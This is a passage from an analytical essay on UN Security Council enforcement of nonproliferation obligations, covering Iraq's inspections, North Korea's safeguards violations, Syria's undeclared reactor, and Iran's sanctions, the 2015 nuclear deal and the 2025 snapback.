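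Inspections resumed on 27 November. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that Iraq could not account for chemical bombs holding about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He also said Iraq had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed the 8,500 litres of anthrax it admitted making, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days*. These weapons might still have existed, or Iraq might have destroyed them in 1991 and kept no proof, but many listeners considered only the first possibility. By mid-February, after more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, UNMOVIC had found a small number of empty chemical munitions, according to ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far*.

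On 7 March Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that inspectors had faced far fewer difficulties over access than UNSCOM had, and suggested that strong outside pressure might be the reason. Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range, and Blix called this the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s. But he said Iraq's cooperation had not been "immediate", and only 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews had accepted its conditions. He estimated that settling the main remaining questions would take months, and said that monitoring would continue after that.

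The IAEA's report of the same day, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, was clearer. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei described 218 inspections at 141 sites and said that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme. He also addressed two of the main pieces of evidence against Iraq, saying that the aluminium tubes it had tried to buy were probably for rockets, not centrifuges, and that the documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

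The United States, Britain and Spain were then seeking a second resolution to clear the way for war. Their draft, which CBS News published, noted that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions". France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to go on. Blair blamed France, which had threatened a veto, but Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Iraq Inquiry, said in a statement published by Scoop that by 12 March the sponsors had no chance of even a majority. They abandoned the draft without a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March.

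The Iraq Survey Group then spent more than a year looking for the weapons. It found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 (The Independent) and the biological ones by 1992 (CBS News). The inspectors had also been right about the nuclear programme.

### Had enforcement worked?

Coercion may have disarmed Iraq. ElBaradei said in a 2004 interview, quoted alongside Baute's article, that "a combination of sanctions and inspections managed to disarm Iraq". The Survey Group's evidence supports this view. The Group concluded that Saddam's main aim after 1991 was to end the sanctions, and that he gave up weapons for that purpose while hoping to rebuild them later. It relied heavily on interviews with detainees who feared prosecution and found no written plan for rebuilding the weapons, so its account of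 his intentions is less certain than its finding that the weapons were gone. Military threats also seem to have mattered, as Blix's remarks about outside pressure suggest. Some Council members said in March 2003 that Iraq was cooperating only because an attack was imminent (United Nations).

Critics of the war stress that the enforcers acted against the inspectors' evidence. The Iraq Inquiry found that at the end of January, before the inspectors had most of their results, Blair had accepted an American timetable for war by mid-March. It also found that the United States alone set the timing, that diplomatic options remained, and that the invasion "was therefore not a last resort".

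These two readings are compatible, because pressure had removed the weapons but the governments applying it did not believe that it had. The remaining disagreement is over whether those governments had good reason to go to war anyway. Supporters of the war could point out that Iraq had still not cooperated fully, which was a breach in itself under Resolution 1441. That is a fair reading of the text, but the Council had reserved for itself the decision on how to respond to a breach.

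The stronger argument for invading was about the future. Sanctions were eroding, Saddam wanted his weapons back, and the army on Iraq's borders could not wait there indefinitely. The alternative was the planned long-term monitoring, but the permanent members might not have kept it going, since three of them had abstained when the Council created UNMOVIC.

Great powers often do less about a proven violation than the evidence calls for. In 2003, however, the United States and Britain went further than the evidence supported by invading Iraq. Better inspections would probably not have stopped them, because the inspectors were already reporting what later turned out to be true.

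### Why 1991 was unusual

Resolution 687 passed with twelve votes, including those of all five permanent members, and Iraq had no protector with a veto. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had just lost a war, and foreign troops were still on its territory when the Council voted. The resolution linked their departure to the arrival of UN observers on the border with Kuwait. The embargo was already in place, so nobody had to persuade reluctant governments to start one.

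The Council had initially acted because Iraq had invaded and annexed Kuwait, not because it had broken an arms control treaty. When the Council ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991, it knew only of reports that Iraq had tried to acquire nuclear material. The IAEA Board did not find Iraq in non-compliance until July, more than three months later.

Roberts thinks the treaties still mattered, because governments would not have been willing to impose such harsh terms without global rules against these weapons. That may be right, but the NPT and the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons were both in force throughout the 1980s. When Iraq gassed Iranian troops during the Iran-Iraq War, the same Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions.

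## North Korea and Syria's reactor: referrals the Security Council did not act on

In their January 1992 declaration on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the members of the Security Council promised to "take appropriate measures in the case of any violations notified to them" by the IAEA. The first serious test of that promise came fifteen months later, after inspectors had caught North Korea in a false declaration, largely through laboratory analysis, and the IAEA Board had reported it to the Council. The Council imposed no penalty until October 2006, after North Korea had exploded a nuclear device.

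### What the plutonium samples showed

*The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from the agency's official history, repeats reports that North Korea (the DPRK) joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. North Korea should have accepted safeguards within 18 months but did not do so until April 1992. Its first declaration listed a small working reactor at Yongbyon (its main nuclear centre) and two much larger reactors under construction. It also listed a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had run the plant once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium.

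The inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from extracting it. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes that changes the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. If both samples came from the same batch of fuel, the plutonium product and the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same mixture, but they did not. Laboratories can also date an extraction by measuring how much americium has built up in the plutonium, because reprocessing removes americium and one isotope of plutonium then decays into it at a known rate. A single run of the plant should have produced one date, but the agency's results pointed to several runs.

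Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that North Korea's declared plutonium and declared waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). North Korea must also have had plutonium and waste that it had not declared. The samples proved that the declared history was false, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so they did not prove that North Korea had enough for a bomb.

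The missing waste could settle that. Blix said a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures pointed to two possible stores at Yongbyon. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September 1992, when their hosts told them it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. Its layout resembled that of a waste site inspectors already knew at Tuwaitha, in Iraq.

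### Resolution 825

On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a "special inspection" of the two places, a power the agency had never used at an undeclared site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea replied that both sites were military and objected to the agency's use of third-party information. The Board looked at the pictures in closed session and on 25 February told Blix to report back within a month. North Korea then cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise as a reason to keep inspectors out. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and immediately referred the case to the Security Council. Blix told the Council that safeguards needed its backing when a state resisted them.

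On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, set a deadline or impose a penalty, and said only that it would consider further action if necessary.

Direct talks between the United States and North Korea achieved slightly more. North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. It then let inspectors maintain their seals and cameras but blocked much of their other work. By December 1993, Blix was reporting that these limited checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared plants were peaceful, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The Council responded in March 1994 with another appeal.

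### The 1994 crisis and the Agreed Framework

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from the small reactor, which was the best remaining evidence about its undeclared plutonium. North Korea said the fuel was the reactor's original load, but if operators had replaced an earlier load, that older fuel could have been the source of the plutonium. Inspectors could have checked by measuring rods from known positions in the core. Late that month Blix warned that his inspectors had not been able to take samples properly, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported. The Security Council called for immediate consultations, but North Korea kept removing the rods, so hastily and with so little order that nobody could reconstruct the core's history.

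On 10 June the IAEA Board suspended all non-medical technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency three days later. On 16 June the United States proposed increasingly severe UN sanctions. North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, met the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung and brought back an offer to stop reprocessing in return for diplomatic recognition, an American promise not to attack and access to American nuclear power technology. The Council never voted on the sanctions. Kim died soon afterwards, but the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

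Under this deal North Korea froze the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel plant and the two unfinished reactors, and promised to dismantle them eventually. The United States agreed to organise a consortium that would build two light-water power reactors at a cost of about $4 billion, and to arrange supplies of heavy fuel oil in the meantime. The new reactors would run on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

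Inspection of the two suspected waste sites had to wait, because North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Fischer says people took this to mean at least five to seven years. He writes that Washington in effect decided it could accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not the separation of more. The United States, which had pressed hardest for sanctions, thus agreed to leave unresolved the violation that the Board had reported.

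### The second referral

The consortium poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, although the reactor project was originally meant to be finished in 2003. That October the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which would let the country build a bomb without using the frozen plants. North Korea later denied that they had acknowledged it. The consortium stopped sending oil, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

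In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three-month notice in 1993. Other governments generally held that a new notice period had begun, ending on 10 April. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again on 12 February, but the Council did not meet on it until 9 April.

By then there was no technical question to settle, because North Korea had openly expelled the inspectors, but the Council still did less than in 1993. According to RFE/RL (2003), the American-funded broadcaster, American officials wanted a statement condemning North Korea, but China and Russia opposed it because they feared escalating the crisis. The Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, argued that nothing would work without direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang. The Council's president told reporters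 that members had "expressed their concern", and the American ambassador called the meeting "acceptable".

du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, describe the United States as instrumental in getting the issue onto the agenda but unwilling to press for action. They give several reasons for the Council's caution, including its division over the invasion of Iraq, then three weeks old. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council, was outside the NPT and had reportedly cooperated with North Korea on missiles and uranium enrichment. North Korea had also warned again that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The NPT's members never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

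### Sanctions after the first test

China then hosted talks among six governments. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. On 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718, its first Chapter VII sanctions on North Korea, more than thirteen years after the first referral and almost four after the second.

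Negotiations resumed, and in July 2007 inspectors returned to confirm that five facilities had shut down. North Korea barred them from the reprocessing plant in September 2008, and the inspectors left the country in April 2009. North Korea held another nuclear test the next month. The Council tightened the sanctions after each later test and after some missile launches.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
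|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second test | Ban on most other arms trade; a panel of experts |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third test | Tighter limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth test | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on coal and iron exports |
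| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth test | A cap on coal exports |
| 2371, August 2017 | Long-range missile launches | Full bans on coal, iron and seafood exports |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth test | A ban on textile exports; first cap on oil products |
| 2397, December 2017 | Another long-range missile launch | Cap on refined oil products cut to 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil capped at 4 million; North Korean workers abroad to go home within two years |

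China and Russia voted for every resolution in the table. In Resolution 2397 the Council also said it would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022, and the United States drafted a resolution that would have cut both oil caps by a quarter. On 26 May 2022 thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, the first veto of new sanctions on North Korea. The Council's earlier promise had no effect because keeping it required a new vote that either country could block. Two years later Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts.

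Grossi put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads in April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had estimated about 50 at the start of 2025. Neither figure comes from inspections, because the agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. In June 2026 North Korea unveiled another plant, which South Korea believes enriches uranium. The United States may also be changing its aim, since its latest security and defence strategies no longer mention removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

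### Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. In April 2008, American officials said it had been a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site, let inspectors visit in June 2008 and refused their later requests. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor and should have been declared". On 9 June its Board repeated those words in a resolution that found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council (IAEA (2011)).

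Some supporters of the referral hoped it would set a pattern for dealing with states that refuse to answer serious allegations, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reported that other Board members questioned the grounds for the referral. The United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011) conveyed the case to the Council, which discussed it privately in July but adopted neither a resolution nor a statement. China and Russia, which had voted against the referral in Vienna, saw little reason for the Council to consider a building that no longer existed.

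Inspectors learned more only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities cooperated and identified a second location to the agency, which inspectors visited along with Dair Alzour in August 2026. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes the agency as "able to establish" that the old government had failed to report nuclear material and facilities, including an unfinished reactor, a plant for making its fuel and a storage site. The same confidential report was more cautious about the bombed site, still calling it "very likely" a reactor, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Grossi said publicly, without that qualification, that the reactor was almost complete and of a type that is very efficient at producing material for weapons (Al-Monitor's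 *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)), and that only the fuel had yet to be loaded (The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026)).

The agency also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). The material is now under safeguards. On 9 September 2026, the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. It referred Iran to the Security Council the same day.

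The bombing left Syria's reactor fuel untouched. If the rods date from before 2007, as seems likely, Syria kept them outside safeguards for about nineteen years, through a civil war. Council pressure for access might have uncovered them earlier, although Assad could have refused that too. The Council's silence is partly defensible, because the reactor was already gone by 2011 and natural uranium is not much use for a bomb without a working one.

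### Why the Council held back

Uncertainty about the evidence mattered most in Syria's case, because the building was gone and some governments found the agency's reasoning too weak. It explains much less about the Council's response to North Korea. The Council passed a resolution in 1993, when nobody knew how much plutonium was missing, but could not agree on a written statement ten years later, when North Korea had clearly expelled the inspectors.

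China shielded North Korea in some cases but not all. It abstained in 1993, blocked the statement in 2003 and then supported sanctions for eleven years. Its vote changed in 2006 because North Korea set off a nuclear explosion near the Chinese border, which embarrassed Beijing after it had urged patience. Beijing was willing to punish tests but seemed much less willing to punish the safeguards violations that led to them. By 2022, with the war in Ukraine and worsening relations with Washington, it would no longer support new sanctions even after missile launches. China's conduct also does not explain why the United States asked for so little in 2003.

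Fear of war can probably explain why the Security Council did not act on North Korea in 1994 and 2003. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so South Korea and the American troops stationed there would have borne the first retaliation. Iraq had no comparable threat left after its defeat in 1991. North Korea could easily warn that sanctions meant war, and it may have been bluffing, since the Council imposed sanctions in 2006 and no war followed. But governments at the time could not know whether it was, and a wrong guess could have led to a devastating war.

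The prospect of negotiations gave governments a reason to wait. Lavrov and the Chinese ambassador wanted talks, and Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, said the next step should be "to get the parties talking" (UN News' *Security Council holds talks on DPR of Korea nuclear issue*). Du Preez and Potter were disappointed by the Council's silence, but they also advised against threatening sanctions. Talks led to the 1994 freeze and the 2007 shutdown, among other results, but North Korea could keep working on its nuclear program while other governments prepared for the next round.

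The delays set enforcement back considerably. While the Council was making appeals in 1993 and 1994, North Korea removed the fuel that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. After the second referral, it extracted plutonium from that fuel and then tested a weapon. Baker notes that every undeclared nuclear programme that early safeguards failed to detect came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Inspectors uncovered North Korea's false declaration fourteen years before its first test, which should have been ample warning.

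### The defence of the 1994 deal

Critics said that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done, and that other states would follow its example. Supporters answered that nobody had offered a credible alternative. The freeze did prevent a great deal of plutonium production. By Fischer's figures, the 50-megawatt reactor that North Korea expected to finish in 1995 could have made 40 to 50 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten warheads. From 1996 to 2002, that would have been enough for 35 to 70 warheads, roughly as many as North Korea may have today. This is an upper limit, since the reactor might have opened late or run badly. North Korea never finished it, so part of the delay continued after the deal ended.

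It is impossible to know whether sanctions would have delayed the programme more than the freeze did. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after sanctions began in 2006, which is evidence against sanctions. But it already had a bomb by then. In 1994 it was poorer and had recently lost Soviet support, so early sanctions might have hurt it more, though they would have needed enforcement by China, its main remaining supplier. On balance, the freeze's defenders have the better case on plutonium, because the freeze verifiably shut the known plants for eight years, which the Council never achieved.

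Their case is weaker on the rest of the programme. The freeze covered only particular buildings, so enrichment could go on elsewhere. American intelligence also dated the start of construction at Dair Alzour to 2001. If its account of North Korean help is correct, North Korea was helping to build a reactor in Syria while its own stood idle.

The deal's supporters had also promised that every benefit would lapse if North Korea cheated. The oil shipments stopped in 2002, and the consortium later abandoned the half-built reactors. But North Korea still had its old reactor, its reprocessing plant and the used fuel that inspectors had been guarding, which gave it enough plutonium to build its first weapons.

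## Iran: sanctions, a negotiated deal and their automatic return

Iran's first case went through every step of the enforcement procedure. The IAEA Board found a violation in 2005, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for their removal. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal while Iran was still complying. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions under a rule that prevented China and Russia from vetoing the move. China and Russia denied that the sanctions were in force.

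### The first referral and six resolutions

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, using front companies as cover (Carnegie Endowment). President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the Natanz facility (United States Institute of Peace, *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*). Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium there. In June 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed to declare certain nuclear material and activities, but he did not declare it in breach of the NPT (RFE/RL).

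Natanz was an enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas to raise that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually about 90. The NPT lets its members enrich uranium under safeguards, so the plant was not illegal in itself. Iran's offence was processing nuclear material for years without telling the IAEA.

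Britain, France and Germany (the E3) persuaded Iran to suspend its enrichment work in 2003 and again in 2004 while they negotiated. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, and the Board found it in non-compliance the next month. In January 2006 Iran restarted enrichment research, and in February the Board referred the case to the Council. The Council went beyond asking for a corrected declaration and ordered Iran to stop enriching until inspectors could vouch for the programme. When Iran refused, the Council kept adding penalties.

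| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | A binding demand to suspend enrichment within a month; no sanctions |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | A ban on supplying nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; a sanctions committee |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | A ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel bans; calls to inspect suspect cargo and watch Iranian banks |
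| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Nothing new; it repeated the earlier demands |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | A ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; a ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads; a panel of experts |

China and Russia voted for all six resolutions, none of which restricted Iran's oil exports, its main source of income. Russia took the sanctions seriously once it had accepted them. In September 2010 it cancelled a sale of S-300 air-defence missiles to Iran, although Resolution 1929 did not clearly cover the missiles.

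### Oil, banks and centrifuges

The United States and the European Union imposed the most economically damaging measures. Under a US law of July 2010, foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks could lose access to the US financial system, and therefore to dollars. At the end of 2011, Congress extended this penalty to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, unless their country was significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012, SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks send payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks. That July, the EU stopped importing Iranian oil and barred its insurers from covering shipments of it.

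Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than one million in 2013. The economy shrank by roughly 7 per cent in the Iranian year that ended in March 2013, inflation passed 40 per cent, and the rial lost more than half its value against the dollar in two years. In 2015 the US Treasury estimated that Iran's economy was 15 to 20 per cent smaller than it would have been on its earlier path. The Treasury ran the sanctions, so it had an interest in crediting them. The Iranian government's own economic policies also caused some of the damage, but a fall of that size in oil exports would have hurt any government.

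The nuclear programme grew throughout. When the Council adopted Resolution 1696, Iran was running one experimental group of 164 centrifuges. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, and about 10,000 of them were enriching uranium. Many of the centrifuges were in a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had disclosed this plant only in 2009. From 2010 it also enriched some uranium to 20 per cent.

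The sanctions never got Iran to suspend enrichment, which was what the Council had demanded. Their defenders point to Hassan Rouhani's election as president in June 2013, on a promise to end Iran's isolation, and to the interim agreement that followed in November. But American and Iranian officials had started meeting secretly in Oman before the election, and the talks also advanced because Washington stopped insisting on zero enrichment. Rouhani's election and Washington's shift happened within about a year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Iran wanted sanctions relief badly enough to accept limits, and its programme was by then large enough to make the other side accept a good deal of enrichment.

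### The 2015 deal

Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015. The Council unanimously endorsed it six days later in Resolution 2231.

The American negotiators worked backwards from breakout time, which here meant the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb once it decided to break the deal. Building the bomb itself would take longer. They estimated that Iran's breakout time before the agreement was two to three months, and they wanted at least a year. Breakout time depends on the number and type of centrifuges, the amount of enriched uranium in stock, and how far Iran has already enriched it. The level of enrichment matters more than the percentages suggest, because most of the work comes at the start. By the standard formula, raising natural uranium to 3.67 per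 cent takes roughly 60 per cent of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes nearly nine-tenths of that effort, and reaching 60 per cent takes more than 95 per cent of it.

This is why the deal capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that a first weapon could require 25 kilograms. Iran would have had to make most of the material for a bomb from natural uranium, with a third of its former centrifuges. Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Council that Iran would give up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, which had been enough for ten weapons (UN (2015)).

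The table's last column shows how far Iran had moved by May 2025. Most of its data are IAEA figures cited in the E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), which accused Iran of breaking the deal.

| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent for 15 years | Up to 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | Enough for about ten weapons | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride for 15 years | 8,413 kg, including 408.6 kg at up to 60 per cent |
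| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 for ten years, 5,060 of them enriching | No continuous record of production or stocks |
| Fordow | Enriching | No enrichment for 15 years | Enriching to 60 per cent |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | At least a year, for ten years | Probably under a week, by an American estimate |

The E3 compared the 8,413 kilograms with the 300-kilogram limit. This comparison understates the excess, because the IAEA counts only the weight of the uranium, while the limit counts the weight of the whole compound. Measured as uranium alone, the limit was about 203 kilograms, so Iran held roughly forty times the permitted amount.

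Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25. If it refused access to an undeclared site, the dispute could last at most 24 days, and five votes on the deal's eight-member Joint Commission were enough to order access. The United States, the E3 and the EU held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an inspection. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. The evidence from Iran's undeclared sites is mixed, since Iran had cleaned up Lavisan-Shian but left uranium particles at Turquzabad.

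On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had cut its programme to the agreed size, and the UN sanctions ended the same day, though an arms embargo remained until October 2020 and missile restrictions until October 2023. For more than three years the agency found Iran within the limits, except on two occasions in 2016 when it had slightly too much heavy water, which some reactors use as a coolant. France, Germany and the UK, which later accused Iran of breaking the deal, do not dispute this. They wrote in 2025 that the agency had reported Iranian non-performance "since July 2019".

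### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions by November. His administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much in return for too little and didn't provide for enough inspection (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). The other participants stayed in, but their companies feared American penalties and left Iran. The E3 set up a payment channel, INSTEX, to keep some trade going, but it completed one transaction before they closed it.

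Iran had no effective remedy. Any participant could complain to the Security Council about another's "significant non-performance", but the only penalty a complaint could trigger was the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The negotiators had designed enforcement against the party with the suspect programme, so the party with the most economic power could leave without penalty.

Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to break them in stages. It exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. In January 2021 it resumed enriching to 20 per cent. The next month it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring, and in April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 per cent. Russia and China describe this as a response to American conduct. The order of events supports this account but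 does not explain why the response had to include a stockpile at 60 per cent, for which the E3 saw no credible civilian use, or why Iran kept enlarging it during talks in 2021 and 2022 on restoring the deal. The E3 blame Iran for rejecting two draft settlements in 2022. The Russian Foreign Ministry says that Iran was ready to return to the deal that December and the Western states were not.

### Snapback, step by step

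In 2015 the Americans and Europeans feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231 therefore contains a procedure, usually called snapback, under which the old sanctions return by default.

1. A state that takes part in the JCPOA notifies the Security Council that it believes another participant is in significant non-performance.
2. The Council then has thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
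3. The usual voting rules apply to the draft, including the veto.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, Resolutions 1696 to 1929 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. If the complaining state reports before then that the problem is resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

Normally a permanent member protects a friendly state by voting against sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes instead on a resolution to continue the relief, which needs nine votes in favour and which the United States, Britain or France can defeat alone. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, even because no vote is held, the sanctions return. The Council protected contracts that companies had legitimately signed before the sanctions returned, and it recorded Iran's warning that it would stop honouring the deal if they did. In paragraph 27 it added that the arrangement should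 set no precedent for any other state.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States was the first to try to use the procedure, two years after leaving the deal. The UN arms embargo was about to expire, and on 14 August 2020 only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for an American draft resolution to extend it. China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a snapback notice. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to the Council's president to oppose the notice.

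They objected that the United States had left the deal and so was no longer a participant entitled to complain. Resolution 2231 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and Washington argued that it kept that status for the purposes of the resolution even after leaving the deal. Indonesia, which presided over the Council, said it was "not in a position to take further action" (DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020)).

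When the thirty days ran out, the United States declared the sanctions restored and threatened to punish any country that ignored them. *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions* (Davenport, 2020) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres refused to implement them because of the "uncertainty" over their status. The E3 wrote that the American notice was "incapable of having any legal effect". Iran had threatened to retaliate but announced no new breaches at the time. The American reading had some basis in the wording, but almost nobody acted on it, and the arms embargo expired in October.

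### The European notice of 2025

The E3 had never left the deal, but snapback would expire on 18 October 2025. In July they offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to negotiations. Iran did not accept, and the E3 sent their notice on 28 August, two months after the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. China and Russia put forward a rival draft the same day to extend the resolution for six months (Security Council Report (2025)).

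South Korea, as president of the Council, put the required draft resolution to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the UN meeting record. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even without a veto. The automatic return rule still mattered, because under the ordinary procedure the E3 would have needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

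Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September to resume cooperation at all nuclear sites, including the bombed ones. Russia and China cited this as a reason to wait. France answered that Iran had not accounted for 450 kilograms of enriched uranium or agreed to substantive negotiations. Slovenia said any extension should have precise conditions. On 26 September the six-month extension failed by the same margin, four votes to nine with two abstentions (UN (2025)).

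The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, the evening of the 27th in New York. They include an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear technology (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). They also require Iran to suspend all enrichment, a demand the deal had dropped. This time the UN Secretariat notified every member state and put the sanctions lists back online, according to the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025).

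### The Russian and Chinese case

Russia told the Council on 26 September that there had been no snapback "and there will be no snapback". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) gives two legal reasons. The first is that the E3 skipped the JCPOA's requirement to take a complaint to the Joint Commission before going to the Council. The E3 reply that they took their complaint to the Commission on 14 January 2020, that the EU official who coordinated the deal acknowledged it the same day, and that the Commission met about it in February. Moscow maintains that the Commission never considered the complaint.

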